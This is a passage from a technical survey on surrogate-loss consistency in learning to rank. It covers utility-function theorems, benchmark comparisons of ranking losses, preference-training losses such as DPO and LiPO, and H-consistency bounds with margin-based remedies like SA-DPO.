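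A set of rankings is connected if we can turn any member into any other by swapping neighboring items without leaving the set. Calauzènes and Usunier proved that a metric has a utility function exactly when its set of best rankings is connected for every distribution. In the disagreement example, the shortest path from 2, 3, 1 to 3, 1, 2 goes through 3, 2, 1, which has a higher loss, 0.75. The best orders for ERR are separated in the same way. For AP, the two orders with A last are neighbors, and so are the two with A first, but every path between these pairs goes through an order with A in the middle.

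| Target | Utility of item $i$ |
|---|---|
| Precision in the first $K$ results | $y_i$ |
| AUC | $y_i/(n_+n_-)$ |
| DCG | $2^{y_i}-1$ |
| NDCG | $(2^{y_i}-1)/Z$ |
| Spearman correlation with a full ranking | $n$ minus the item's rank in the judgment |
| AP, ERR, pairwise disagreement | none |

Whenever some convex loss on scores is consistent, a regression is consistent too. The near-optimal scores of a calibrated convex loss form a convex set, which is connected, and the orders they produce are exactly the best ones. The set of best orders is therefore also connected, so a utility function exists. *Order-Preserving Losses and Standardized Supervision* had established this link only for order-preserving losses.

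The theorem also supplies a formula for the utilities. Item $i$'s utility is minus the total loss of all rankings that put $i$ first:

$$\tilde u_i(y) = -\sum_{\sigma:\ \sigma(1)=i} L(\sigma, y).$$

If a metric has any utility function, $\tilde u$ is one. For DCG with three items, $\tilde u$ equals 0.869 times the item's gain plus a term shared by all three, so it sorts them by gain. For pairwise disagreement, sorting by $\tilde u$ means sorting by net wins, which fails in the three-item example. For AP, $\tilde u$ moves page A from last place to first when the share of users who want the animal falls from 38.5% to 36.4%. At 37.5%, the expected AP is 0.740 instead of 0.750.

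Calauzènes and Usunier conclude that designers should justify an elaborate convex loss on the grounds that it needs less data, not that it fits the metric better. The theorem supports this when scores are unrestricted and data is unlimited, but it does not imply that regression works as well as other convex losses when the model is restricted.

### What non-convex losses cost

Without the requirement of convexity, consistent losses exist for every metric in the table. One method draws a random ranking from the scores, with the same series of softmax choices as in ListMLE, and uses the average target loss of that ranking:

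$$\Phi(s,y) = \sum_\sigma P_s(\sigma)\,L(\sigma,y).$$

Calauzènes and Usunier prove that this smoothed loss is always calibrated. It is also differentiable, but gradient descent may not reach its lowest values.

In the example with 1% of the probability moved to item 2, the order 3, 1, 2 has a loss of 0.515 and the best order has a loss of 0.495. As the scores spread out in the order 3, 1, 2, the smoothed loss approaches 0.515. To reach the best order from there, gradient descent would have to pass through a tie between items 1 and 2, where the smoothed loss is at least 0.63, so it stays in a bad valley. When a metric has no utility function, every calibrated loss with bounded values and slopes has bad valleys for a set of distributions with positive volume.

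To find out how common the problem is, Calauzènes and Usunier drew distributions of relevance labels uniformly at random and counted the local minima of the expected ERR loss, meaning rankings that no swap of adjacent items improves. With eight items, nearly 70% of the distributions had several local minima, and some had as many as 23. With four items, a quarter of the suboptimal local minima were worse than the best ranking by more than 10% of the difference in loss between the best and worst rankings. They found similar results for AP. Real queries may have fewer local minima, since uniform sampling includes many label distributions that a search engine would never see.

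They also ran gradient descent on the smoothed loss, using random distributions on which the metric itself had bad local minima. Starting with all scores near zero worked best, but some runs still got stuck.

The best order can also change abruptly. For AP, page A should jump straight from last place to first when the share of animal-seekers passes 38.5%. A model whose scores change gradually with the query cannot follow such a jump exactly. Calauzènes and Usunier prove that, for some distributions, the excess risk of a bounded, calibrated loss with limited slopes stays above some positive amount, whatever limit is placed on how steeply the scores may change. Metrics with a utility function avoid this problem, because expected utilities change only as fast as the distribution of feedback does.

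### How much an inconsistent loss can cost

Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018) point out in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates* that noise conditions are usually impossible to verify on real data. They instead allow every distribution and bound the remaining error using the calibration function $H(\varepsilon)$, the smallest excess surrogate risk at which the excess target risk can be $\varepsilon$ or more. $H$ is positive for every $\varepsilon > 0$ when the surrogate is consistent. For an inconsistent surrogate, $H$ is zero up to some level $\eta$ and positive beyond it, so minimizing the surrogate guarantees an excess target risk of at most $\eta$.

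They study a quadratic loss that fits a score for each whole ranking to minus its target loss. To make prediction fast, they restrict these scores to the form $\sum_i \theta_i/r_i$, with one learned number $\theta_i$ per item. Sorting by $\theta$ then gives the highest-scoring ranking. A simple version of their bound is

$$H(\varepsilon) \;\ge\; \min_{\sigma\ne\tau}\ \frac{\max(\varepsilon-\xi_{\sigma\tau},\,0)^2}{2\,n!\,\lVert P(e_\sigma-e_\tau)\rVert^2}.$$

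Here $P$ projects onto the scores that the model can produce, and $e_\sigma$ is the vector with a 1 for ranking $\sigma$ and 0 elsewhere. The number $\xi_{\sigma\tau}$ is the part of the loss difference between $\sigma$ and $\tau$ that the model cannot express, maximized over all judgments. If the model can express every difference, $\xi$ is zero and the bound is the one for a consistent loss. The denominator grows only linearly with the length of the list, despite the factor $n!$.

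Struminsky and his co-authors calculated that $\eta$ is about 0.08 for AP with five items, so a model trained with this loss can lose up to that much AP, however much data it has. For longer lists, they computed a lower bound on $\eta$ that grows with the number of items.

The loss depends on the training targets as well. For pages A, B and D, the three regressions that sort by one number per item move A to the top at different shares of animal-seekers:

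| Method | Share at which A moves to the top | Largest loss in AP |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on $y_i/n_+$ | 33.3% | 0.056 |
| Regression on $\tilde u$ | 36.4% | 0.023 |
| Quadratic loss with scores $\sum_i \theta_i/r_i$ | 37.3% | 0.012 |
| Best order for AP | 38.5% | 0 |

All three regressions are inconsistent with AP, but the quadratic loss does much better than the regression on $y_i/n_+$ on this distribution. The comparison could come out differently on other distributions.

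An inconsistent loss can also have an advantage in training. Struminsky and colleagues compared the restricted model with a consistent one that learns $n(n+1)/2$ numbers. The restricted model has no guarantee for errors below $\eta$, but its bound on $H$ rises faster above $\eta$. In their analysis, the number of training steps is inversely proportional to the square of this bound, so the restricted model can need fewer steps to reach moderate accuracy. It also predicts by sorting, while the consistent model must solve a quadratic assignment problem for each list.

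## What benchmark comparisons show, 2007–2026

With limited data and training time, an inconsistent loss can produce a better model than a consistent one, so only experiments can show how much consistency matters in practice. *A Domain Generalization Perspective on Listwise Context Modeling* (2019) states the usual view that pairwise and listwise methods generally outperform pointwise ones. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons of whole systems, which differ in their models and tuning as well as their losses.

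### LETOR

Microsoft Research Asia released LETOR, the first public benchmark for learning to rank, in April 2007. Chapelle and Chang (2011) report in *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* that the LETOR 3.0 datasets have 50 to 106 queries each, which is too few to establish significant differences between methods. They cite SoftRank, Taylor and colleagues' smooth approximation of NDCG, which beat squared error by 15.8% in NDCG on small public datasets but gave similar results to it on the SoftRank team's own web search data.

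The LETOR comparisons also used simple models. According to *Is Learning to Rank Worth It?* (2013), 10 of the 12 official baselines for version 3.0 use linear scoring functions.

The script that computes NDCG can affect the result. In *An apple-to-apple comparison of Learning-to-rank algorithms* (2012), Busa-Fekete, Szarvas and colleagues trained six methods on MQ2008, a LETOR 4.0 dataset with about 800 labeled queries (Qin and Liu, *Introducing LETOR 4.0 Datasets*, 2013). Some scripts score a query without relevant documents as 0 and others as 1, which shifts every method's average by 0.28. The LETOR 4.0 script also gives 0 to any query with fewer than ten documents, however good the ranking. Under one script, the six methods scored between 0.482 and 0.506. But AdaRank, a boosting method that uses NDCG during training, scored from 0.420 to 0.492 depending on which version of NDCG it trained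 with.

### The Yahoo challenge

In 2010 Yahoo released a much larger dataset and held a contest on it. The main track had 19,944 training queries and 6,983 test queries, with grades from professional editors, and ranked the teams by ERR. Chapelle and Chang report these test results:

| Method | Model | ERR |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking SVM | linear | 0.4368 |
| Squared error | boosted trees | 0.4620 |
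| Winning entry | 12 models, eight of them LambdaMART | 0.4686 |

The regression used the targets $(2^y-1)/16$, which are proportional to the DCG gains, so by Cossock and Zhang's argument its loss is consistent with DCG. No convex loss is consistent with ERR. The regression came within 1.4% of the winner, although the organizers had tuned it with only a crude search and the contestants had three months and could combine many models. In a second track with a smaller training set, an entry that used plain regression trees came fourth, 0.0018 behind the winner, which was not a significant difference at the 5% level.

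Communications of the ACM attributed Microsoft's win in the main track partly to training for ERR. Microsoft led the runner-up by only 0.0008 (p = 0.26), so the difference may have been due to chance.

Ferng, Wang and colleagues at National Taiwan University tried six approaches and found that the pointwise ones generally did better than the pairwise and listwise ones. Their final ensemble reached an ERR of 0.4565 on the validation data, almost the same as the 0.4563 of the organizers' single regression model.

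Chapelle and Chang had expected more from advanced ranking methods. They suggest that some published improvements were due to chance, and that the choice of loss matters less when the model is flexible. The loss determines which compromises a linear model makes when it cannot fit all the data, and an ensemble of trees has to make fewer compromises. The gap between Ranking SVM and the regression is consistent with this explanation but does not test it, because the two methods differ in both loss and model.

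### Counting wins across 20 datasets

Tax, Bockting and Hiemstra (2015), in *A Cross-Benchmark Comparison of 87 Learning to Rank Methods*, collected published results on 20 datasets. Few methods had results on all of them, so Tax and colleagues counted only the comparisons for which both methods had a published result, and divided each method's wins by its number of comparisons. They left missing results out instead of estimating them. These methods had the best combinations of wins and evidence, meaning that no other method had both a higher share of wins and more comparisons:

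| Method | Comparisons | Share won |
|---|---|---|
| ListNet | 931 | 0.495 |
| SmoothRank | 653 | 0.600 |
| FenchelRank | 505 | 0.731 |
| FSMRank | 482 | 0.759 |
| LRUF | 460 | 0.978 |

The method with the fewest comparisons won the highest share of its comparisons. LRUF's NDCG results come from a single study on three LETOR datasets. LambdaMART won all its comparisons on NDCG over the first ten results, but it had a usable result on only one dataset. Leaving out missing results is fair if they are missing at random, but Tax and colleagues warn that researchers may publish results on the datasets where their method does best.

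A win also counts the same whether the margin is 0.001 or 0.1, and the methods differ in much more than their loss, so the comparison provides little evidence about consistency. Tax and colleagues also excluded the 2011 study of order-preserving losses by Buffoni and his co-authors because it reported no baseline they could use to check its results. That study was one of the few that tested losses designed to be consistent.

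### Boosted trees and neural networks

A decade later, new methods were still measured against LambdaMART, but papers disagreed about whether neural networks had outperformed it. Qin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Are Neural Rankers Still Outperformed by Gradient Boosted Decision Trees?*, traced much of the confusion to the use of two different LambdaMART implementations, RankLib's and LightGBM's. They compared the two on the Yahoo data and two other web search datasets, Microsoft's MSLR-WEB30K and Istella, each with about 19,000 to 21,000 training queries. The table gives NDCG over the first ten results, multiplied by 100.

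| Model | MSLR | Yahoo | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMART in RankLib | 46.46 | 74.58 | 65.91 |
| Best earlier neural ranker | 47.31 | 76.77 | 68.34 |
| LambdaMART in LightGBM | 51.48 | 78.02 | 76.07 |
| Improved neural network | 52.88 | 77.66 | 75.30 |
| Average of 3–5 such networks | **53.73** | 77.97 | **76.44** |

Earlier neural rankers beat the RankLib implementation of LambdaMART but lost clearly to the LightGBM one. Qin et al. tuned both implementations extensively, so the gap of 5 to 10 points between them on MSLR and Istella comes from the implementation, not from LambdaMART's weights.

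To improve the network, they took logarithms of the input features, let the documents in a list influence each other's scores, and trained larger networks with random noise added to the inputs. On MSLR, taking logarithms alone raised a plain network's score from 47.22 to 50.35. The final system was significantly better than LightGBM's LambdaMART on MSLR and roughly equal to it on the other two datasets. It used a softmax loss, so the systems compared again differ in both model and loss.

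*TSPRank* (2024) cites the study as evidence that LambdaMART consistently beats listwise neural rankers. That is true of the earlier networks, but not of the improved ones on MSLR. Later results favor neural networks in some settings. In *Born Again Neural Rankers*, networks trained on the scores of other networks significantly beat boosted trees on seven of nine measures. *Pretrained Deep Models Outperform GBDTs in Learning-to-Rank Under Label Scarcity* reports that networks do better when labels are scarce and unlabeled data are plentiful. *On Gradient Boosted Decision Trees and Neural Rankers* (2023) points out that limits on training time and hardware cost can also determine which model to use in a deployed system.

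### Changing only the loss

Qin and colleagues also ran an experiment that is more relevant to consistency. They trained a standard feed-forward network with each of eight losses, searching over optimizers and learning rates each time. The table gives NDCG for the first result and for the first ten results for six of these losses.

| Loss | MSLR, first | MSLR, ten | Istella, first | Istella, ten |
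|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 47.65 | 48.47 | 67.62 | 69.51 |
| RankNet | 46.05 | 48.98 | 69.09 | 71.81 |
| LambdaRank | 45.87 | 48.85 | 68.18 | 70.88 |
| Softmax | 48.30 | **50.35** | 69.78 | **72.49** |
| ApproxNDCG | 49.31 | 49.49 | 70.05 | 70.76 |
| ApproxNDCG with random noise | **49.53** | 49.75 | **71.78** | 71.79 |

Softmax scores 0.7 to 2.3 points higher than RankNet on every measure. But this softmax loss is not consistent with NDCG. It weights each item by its raw grade $y_i$, so its minimizer sorts by average grade instead of average normalized gain.

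ApproxNDCG, by contrast, is consistent with NDCG over the whole list, although it is not convex. It replaces each item's rank with a smooth approximation,

$$\hat r_i = 1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{1}{1+e^{(s_i-s_j)/T}},$$

where $T$ controls the smoothing. Any set of these approximate ranks is a weighted average of actual rankings. Because the discount $1/\log_2(1+r)$ is convex in $r$, the expected approximate NDCG is at most the same weighted average of those rankings' expected NDCG. No scores can therefore do better than the best ranking, and scores spread far apart in the best order come arbitrarily close to its value.

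The consistent loss does better than the inconsistent one on the first result but worse over the first ten. Adding random noise to the scores during training improves ApproxNDCG on all four measures. The noise may help by letting gradient descent escape poor local minima, but it also changes the loss.

The pointwise result is weaker evidence because it depends on whether and how Qin and his co-authors rescaled the grades. Their formula suits labels between 0 and 1. For a grade of 2 or more, the loss falls without limit as the score rises. They also did not test regression on gains with this network, although that is the pointwise loss with theoretical support for DCG.

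The best loss also depends on the model. LambdaRank does poorly in this network, but Qin and colleagues cite earlier work in which boosted trees did better with LambdaMART's loss than with softmax. They also compared two losses in CatBoost, a boosted-tree library. QueryRMSE, a regression loss that uses squared error within each query, scored slightly higher than the pairwise loss YetiRank on MSLR (51.97 vs. 51.31) and Yahoo (78.31 vs. 78.11), but about two points lower on Istella (72.18 vs. 74.12).

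### Rerankers built on language models

Many search systems now use a language model to reorder the results of a faster first search. *Autoregressive Ranking* (2026) notes that in this setting "pointwise" and "listwise" can also describe whether the model outputs one document or a ranked list, regardless of the training loss. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) groups methods by how they score documents. A reranker in its "pointwise" group may have been trained with a ranking loss, as RankT5 was, so comparing the groups does not compare losses.

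### Training on ranked lists of responses

Language models can also learn directly from rankings of their own responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a response's score is

$$s = \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{response})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{response})},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ is a constant. DPO then minimizes the pairwise logistic loss on these scores. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, compared seven losses on the same lists of eight responses. They used a model with 770 million parameters and two datasets, one of Reddit summaries and one of dialogues. A reward model compared all the responses in each list, and each response's label was its average probability of winning.

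The table shows how often a larger language model, PaLM 2, preferred the trained model's output to a reference text. The 95% margins of error are about one percentage point.

| Loss | Summaries | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | 39.9% | 22.0% |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 49.3% | 25.7% |
| Softmax | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| Pairwise hinge | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | 67.1% | 44.8% |
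| ListMLE | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| Pairwise logistic with LambdaRank weights | **68.3%** | **47.9%** |

LambdaRank weights helped on the dialogues, but on the summaries their lead of 1.2 points is within the margins of error. Human raters liked the weighted loss best on both tasks, choosing it for 40% of the summaries, compared with 19% for DPO and 16% for ListMLE. On a third dataset, with human rankings of three responses, the weighted loss won 27.1% of comparisons and DPO won 25.5%, a difference of only two or three of the 155 test prompts.

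Liu and colleagues conclude from the poor pointwise results that labels alone are not enough and that the model needs preferences. The scale of the targets may also explain these results. The average label in a list is 0.5, and with their setting of $\beta = 0.05$, fitting that label under squared error requires the response to become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as before. Pointwise cross-entropy, which did better, is minimized for a label of 0.5 when the response's probability does not change.

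The experiments used the same batch size, learning rate and $\beta$ for every loss, which may suit some losses better than others. The reward model that supplied the labels was also used to select which version of each trained model to keep, so the PaLM 2 and human judgments are better evidence than the reward model's scores.

### Why theory and benchmarks can disagree

Differences in consistency cannot explain the LiPO results. Each list of responses has one fixed set of labels, so with unrestricted scores all seven losses would produce the same order. The differences in performance must come from the limits of the model, the finite data or the optimization. Web search datasets also tend to have little of the noise that makes losses inconsistent. At Yahoo, an editor gave each document one grade, following guidelines meant to reduce disagreement. Some noise remains because documents with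 similar features can have different grades, but none of these comparisons varies the amount of noise.

The benchmark comparisons also do not separate the effects of a restricted model from those of finite data. To do that, researchers would have to train several models with the same set of losses on datasets of different sizes. Liu and colleagues varied the number of responses per prompt and found that only the LambdaRank weights gave steady gains as the lists grew. But longer lists add pairs that share a prompt rather than new prompts.

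The effect of optimization is hard to separate from the effect of the loss because each loss has its own gradients. Qin and colleagues reduced this problem by searching for a good optimizer and learning rate for each loss, but training with a non-convex loss such as ApproxNDCG may still stop at a poor local minimum. Either that or overfitting could explain ApproxNDCG's lower NDCG@10.

Results also depend on the metric. In the Yahoo challenge, ERR and NDCG ordered the submissions similarly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.89, but ranked different submissions first. Liu and colleagues measured the quality of newly generated text, which depends on both how far training moves the model and how the model orders the sampled responses.

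A more direct test would be to train the same network on queries that many people have judged, once with a softmax loss weighted by the grades $y_i$ and once with a softmax loss weighted by the normalized gains $G_i/Z$. The two losses are almost identical, except that only the second is consistent with NDCG. Neither Qin and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues made this comparison.

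## Guarantees for restricted model classes, 2013–2026

A network can represent only some scoring functions, but consistency concerns minimizing the loss over all of them. Minimizing a consistent loss over only the functions the network can represent can therefore still produce a poor ranking. For example, when the bank's logistic regression was limited to one of two features, it used the one with the lower AUC.

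Since 2013, researchers have looked for guarantees that hold for a given class of models. For pairwise losses, they proved that in many common classes no useful guarantee holds for every distribution. To address this, they proposed either leaving out pairs of similar items or requiring a margin between scores.

### A consistent loss that does worse

Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, compared two losses for training linear models to sort inputs into ten classes. Each model scored every class and predicted the one with the highest score. The inputs were artificial, and some linear model classified all of them correctly. Training with a consistent logistic loss gave an average test accuracy of 87.5%, while Crammer and Singer's inconsistent loss gave 94.4%.

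This logistic loss penalizes each class's score separately, so minimizing it keeps lowering the scores of wrong classes even when the right class is well ahead. Crammer and Singer's loss requires only that the right class's score exceed every other score by at least 1.

The proof in the same paper uses a smaller example. Eight points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and each is the only member of its class. Four of them each make up 20% of the data, and the four in between each make up 5%. Least squares fits each class's score to 1 on its own point and to 0 on the others, which is consistent when scores are unrestricted. In a linear model, the best weight vector for a class is its point multiplied by twice its share of the data, which is 0.4 or 0.1. On a rare point, the right class scores 0.1, but each neighboring class scores 0.4 × cos 45° ≈ 0.28. The model therefore misclassifies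 all four rare points, which make up 20% of the data.

Long and Servedio call a loss realizable $\mathcal H$-consistent if minimizing it within a class $\mathcal H$ leads to zero error whenever $\mathcal H$ contains a perfect model. Crammer and Singer's loss has this property for every class that is closed under scaling of the scores. The proof works because the loss compares scores with each other, as pairwise losses also do. The pairwise logistic loss therefore has the property too, by the argument given earlier for noise-free feedback.

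In *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency*, Zhang and Agarwal (2020) found that losses that are inconsistent with linear scores can be consistent with a more carefully chosen class of scoring functions. According to Zhong, they used a larger class of piecewise linear functions.

### Bounds within a class

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, replaced the yes-or-no property with an inequality. Let $R^*(\mathcal H)$ and $R_\Phi^*(\mathcal H)$ be the lowest target and surrogate risks that models in $\mathcal H$ can approach. An $\mathcal H$-consistency bound states that, for every model $h$ in the class,

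$$R(h) - R^*(\mathcal H) + M(\mathcal H) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(R_\Phi(h) - R_\Phi^*(\mathcal H) + M_\Phi(\mathcal H)\big),$$

where $\Gamma$ is a non-decreasing function. A useful bound has a $\Gamma$ that goes to zero at zero.

The terms $M$ and $M_\Phi$ are minimizability gaps. Each is the lowest risk of a single model minus the average risk from choosing the best model in $\mathcal H$ separately for every input. Suppose a model sees only the lengths of two answers, which always differ by one unit, and its score is $w$ times the length, with $w$ between −1 and 1. Half the prompts call for the longer answer and half for the shorter one. A single $w$ can order at most half the pairs correctly, but choosing $w$ separately for each pair would order them all correctly, so the gap for the ranking error is 0.5. The lowest logistic risk for a single $w$ is 0.693, at $w=0$. Choosing $w$ separately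 for each pair would lower it to 0.313, so the surrogate gap is 0.380.

Even for a model with the lowest surrogate risk in the class, the right side of the inequality is then $\Gamma(0.380)$, so a large gap weakens the guarantee. For the class of all functions, both gaps are zero. The inequality then becomes an ordinary excess risk bound and implies consistency, as *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) explains.

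### Pairs that no model can separate

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Pairwise Misranking Loss Surrogates*, proved that no meaningful $H$-consistency bound exists for pairwise ranking with many common model classes, including linear models and neural networks with bounded weights. The obstacle is equicontinuity, a shared limit on how fast the functions in a class can change. In a class of linear models whose weights have norm at most $W$, two items at distance $d$ can differ in score by at most $Wd$, so every model gives nearly equal scores to items that are close enough together.

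Suppose everyone prefers item 2 to item 1, but no model in the class can score them more than 0.01 apart. A model that ties them has a logistic loss of 0.693, and the best model has a loss of 0.688. Their definition treats a tie as ranking one fixed item higher, here item 1, so the tied model has a ranking error of 1 and the best model has an error of 0. If all the data is on this one pair, the minimizability gaps are zero.

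| Largest possible score difference | Best logistic loss | Excess loss of a tie | Excess ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.380 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.049 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.688 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.6926 | 0.0005 | 1 |

Since the excess loss can be arbitrarily small, a function $\Gamma$ that is continuous at zero must be at least 1 everywhere, so the bound doesn't rule out any level of error. For bipartite ranking, where a tie counts as half an error, $\Gamma$ must be at least 1/2. The result doesn't depend on how we count ties. A model that puts item 1 ahead by 0.01 has a loss of 0.698, only 0.010 above the best.

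The classical bound for binary classification still holds for this class because it measures excess loss against all functions, but it gives almost no information about the class. An unrestricted function can bring the loss on this pair close to zero, so the tie has an excess loss of 0.693, at which the bound on the error is exactly 1. The best model in the class makes no error, but its excess loss is 0.688, so the bound on its error is 0.999.

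### How much the worst case matters

The proof puts all the data on one barely separable pair. If such pairs make up 2% of the comparisons, mistakes on them add at most 2 percentage points to the ranking error.

The example also requires people to agree on a preference that the model can hardly express. Suppose instead that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true scores belong to the class. If the class can separate a pair by at most 0.01, then at most 50.25% of people prefer the same item, so misordering the pair adds at most 0.005 to the expected error. The class also contains a function that minimizes the expected logistic loss over all functions, so the classical square-root bound applies unchanged. The negative theorem therefore matters when the true scores lie outside the class.

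### Leaving out close pairs

In *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023), the remedy is to make no prediction for items within a distance $\gamma$ of each other, at a cost $c$ per pair:

$$L^{\text{abs}} = \mathbf 1[\text{wrong order}]\;\mathbf 1[\lVert x-x'\rVert > \gamma] \;+\; c\,\mathbf 1[\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \gamma].$$

For the remaining pairs, a linear model with weights of norm up to $W$ can produce a score difference of at least $W\gamma$ in either direction. When one item is always preferred and $W\gamma$ is below 1, a tie has a hinge loss of 1, while the best model's loss is at most $1-W\gamma$. Each unit of ranking error therefore adds at least $W\gamma$ to the hinge loss, which gives the bound $\Gamma(t) = t/\min(W\gamma, 1)$. If the gaps are zero and the excess hinge risk is 0.005, the bound on excess error is 0.01 for $W\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.5 for $W\gamma = 0.01$.

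Distance alone determines which pairs to skip, so every model incurs the same abstention penalty. The method removes the difficult pairs from the target without improving their order.

Mao and colleagues trained an image network with RankBoost's exponential loss to order CIFAR-10 photographs by class number. It misordered 8.33% of test pairs. Skipping pairs within a distance of 0.7, with a penalty of 0.1 for each, lowered the average loss to 8.25%, but the standard deviations over three runs were 0.15 and 0.07 points, so the difference could be noise. The losses reported for several penalties imply that the rule skipped about 7% of pairs and that the network misordered about 11% of the skipped pairs and 8% of the rest, so close pairs were only moderately harder to order.

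### Adding a margin to the loss

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) apply the negative theorem to reward models and to direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the pairwise logistic loss to $\beta$ times each response's change in log-probability from a reference model. Their condition, which they also call equicontinuity, is weaker. It requires that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there be a prompt and two different responses that no model in the class separates by $\varepsilon$ or more. Near-synonyms are the natural example. The proof again uses one pair and a model that scores both of its members equally.

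It is less clear than the paper suggests that language models satisfy this condition. Equicontinuity requires a single limit on how much scores can change between nearby inputs to hold for the whole class, so it is not enough for each network to be continuous. If a class can order every pair either way and its scores can be multiplied by any constant, it can separate every pair by any amount, so it is not equicontinuous. Mohri and Zhong themselves describe language models as having unbounded scores, and prove that DPO's loss is consistent on finitely many pairs without conflicting preferences when the model can scale its scores freely. The negative theorem fits better when short training or restricted updates keep the scores small.

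The first remedy is to allow only models that separate every pair by at least $\gamma$. This gives a bound with a factor of $1/\gamma$ for the logistic loss (with $\beta=1$). But a continuous model that ranks one response higher for some prompts and the other higher for similar prompts must tie the two somewhere in between, so few useful models qualify.

They therefore put the margin into the loss, as $\phi(u-\gamma)$. Any misordered or tied pair then has a loss of at least $\phi(-\gamma)$, so

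$$R(h) \;\le\; \frac{R_{\phi,\gamma}(h)}{\phi(-\gamma)},$$

where $R_{\phi,\gamma}$ is the expected shifted loss. Subtracting the lowest attainable values gives a bound with the factor $1/\phi(-\gamma)$ and an extra term, the margin approximation gap. This term is large when the class cannot meet the margin or when people disagree.

For the pair that the class can separate by only 0.01, the extra term is almost the whole bound. With $\gamma=1$, a tie has a logistic loss of 1.313 and the best model has a loss of 1.306. Dividing by 1.313 gives 0.006 for the excess loss and 0.994 for the gap, which add up to 1. The proof also works for the ordinary logistic loss ($\gamma=0$), where the two parts are 0.007 and 0.993, so the theorem does not establish the paper's claim that a margin is necessary.

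Adding a margin to the logistic loss changes training. When a pair is correctly ordered with a score difference of 1, the ordinary logistic loss pushes the scores apart with a gradient of magnitude 0.27, and a margin of 1 raises this to 0.50. A margin has no such effect on the exponential loss because it only multiplies that loss by a constant.

### Margins that depend on meaning

A fixed margin requires the same separation between two near-synonyms as between a good answer and a bad one. Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) instead uses a margin of $\tau\,\Delta(y,y')$, where $\Delta$ measures how much two responses differ in meaning. In the main experiments, $\Delta$ is one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings and $\tau$ is about 3.4, so responses at a distance of 0.02 get a margin of 0.07 and responses at a distance of 0.5 get a margin of 1.7.

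The guarantee for SA-DPO applies to a version that divides each pair's loss by $\phi(-\tau\Delta)$. This would give the pair with the small margin about 2.6 times the weight of the other, but SA-DPO as trained omits these weights.

Mohri and Zhong tested SA-DPO on 100 artificial pairs of almost identical responses. DPO's loss stopped at 0.17 and SA-DPO's fell to 0.003, which they interpret as more stable training. But the learned score difference was about 1.7 with DPO and 6.3 with SA-DPO, which is a worse result if the aim is to avoid inventing differences between synonyms. DPO has no margin to relax, so SA-DPO can only require more separation than DPO does.

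### Losses with steeper tails

If the models in a class can separate the scores of a pair by at most $K$, a margin $\gamma$ above $K$ leaves a loss that training cannot remove. Mohri and Zhong compare surrogate losses $\phi$ by the ratio $\phi(K-\gamma)/\phi(-\gamma)$, where lower is better. The table gives this ratio for $K=5$.

| Loss | No margin | Margin 5 | Margin 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.010 | 0.138 | 0.501 |
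| Hinge | 0 | 0.167 | 0.545 |
| Squared hinge | 0 | 0.028 | 0.298 |
| Cubic hinge, $\max(0,1-u)^3$ | 0 | 0.005 | 0.162 |

Steeper losses do better at a given margin above $K$, but the ratio rises with the margin for every loss. Steep tails, like that of the exponential loss, also give mistaken judgments more influence. A pair whose scores are in the wrong order by 3 has a cubic hinge loss of 64 and a logistic loss of 3.05.

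In an experiment on human comparisons with a margin of 1, the final accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO (a variant with a squared loss) and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. The near-perfect result probably reflects fit to the training pairs rather than accuracy on new ones.

### Results on preference data

The larger experiments compare DPO, SA-DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO with a fixed margin and no reference model. Mohri and Zhong trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5-7B on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, two public preference datasets. They split the test pairs at the median distance in meaning. The first five rows give the share of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over five runs.

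| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | **79.0%** |
| UltraFeedback, ambiguous | 71.6% | 72.2% | **73.4%** |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | **70.0%** |
| Argilla, distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | **79.8%** |
| Argilla, ambiguous | 72.7% | 73.3% | **74.6%** |
| Qwen model, margin met | 58.0% | 63.0% | **72.3%** |

SA-DPO orders about 2 percentage points more pairs correctly than DPO on both halves of each dataset, with standard deviations of 0.6 points or less. The gain is largest on the most ambiguous pairs. These pairs have small margins, so SA-DPO's loss on them differs least from DPO's, and the improvement may come from what the model learns on other pairs. The comparison with SimPO changes both the margin and the use of a reference model.

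The last row favors SA-DPO by design, since it measures how often a model reaches a target margin and DPO does not train models to reach one. Doubling all the scores would also raise this percentage without changing the order of any pair.

SA-DPO's generated responses beat DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons on 200 prompts, as judged by PairRM, a model that compares responses. If we treat the prompts as independent, the 95% interval is about 52% to 65%. SA-DPO probably does somewhat better on PairRM's comparisons, but the test doesn't establish that people would prefer its responses.

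### Ranking accuracy after preference training

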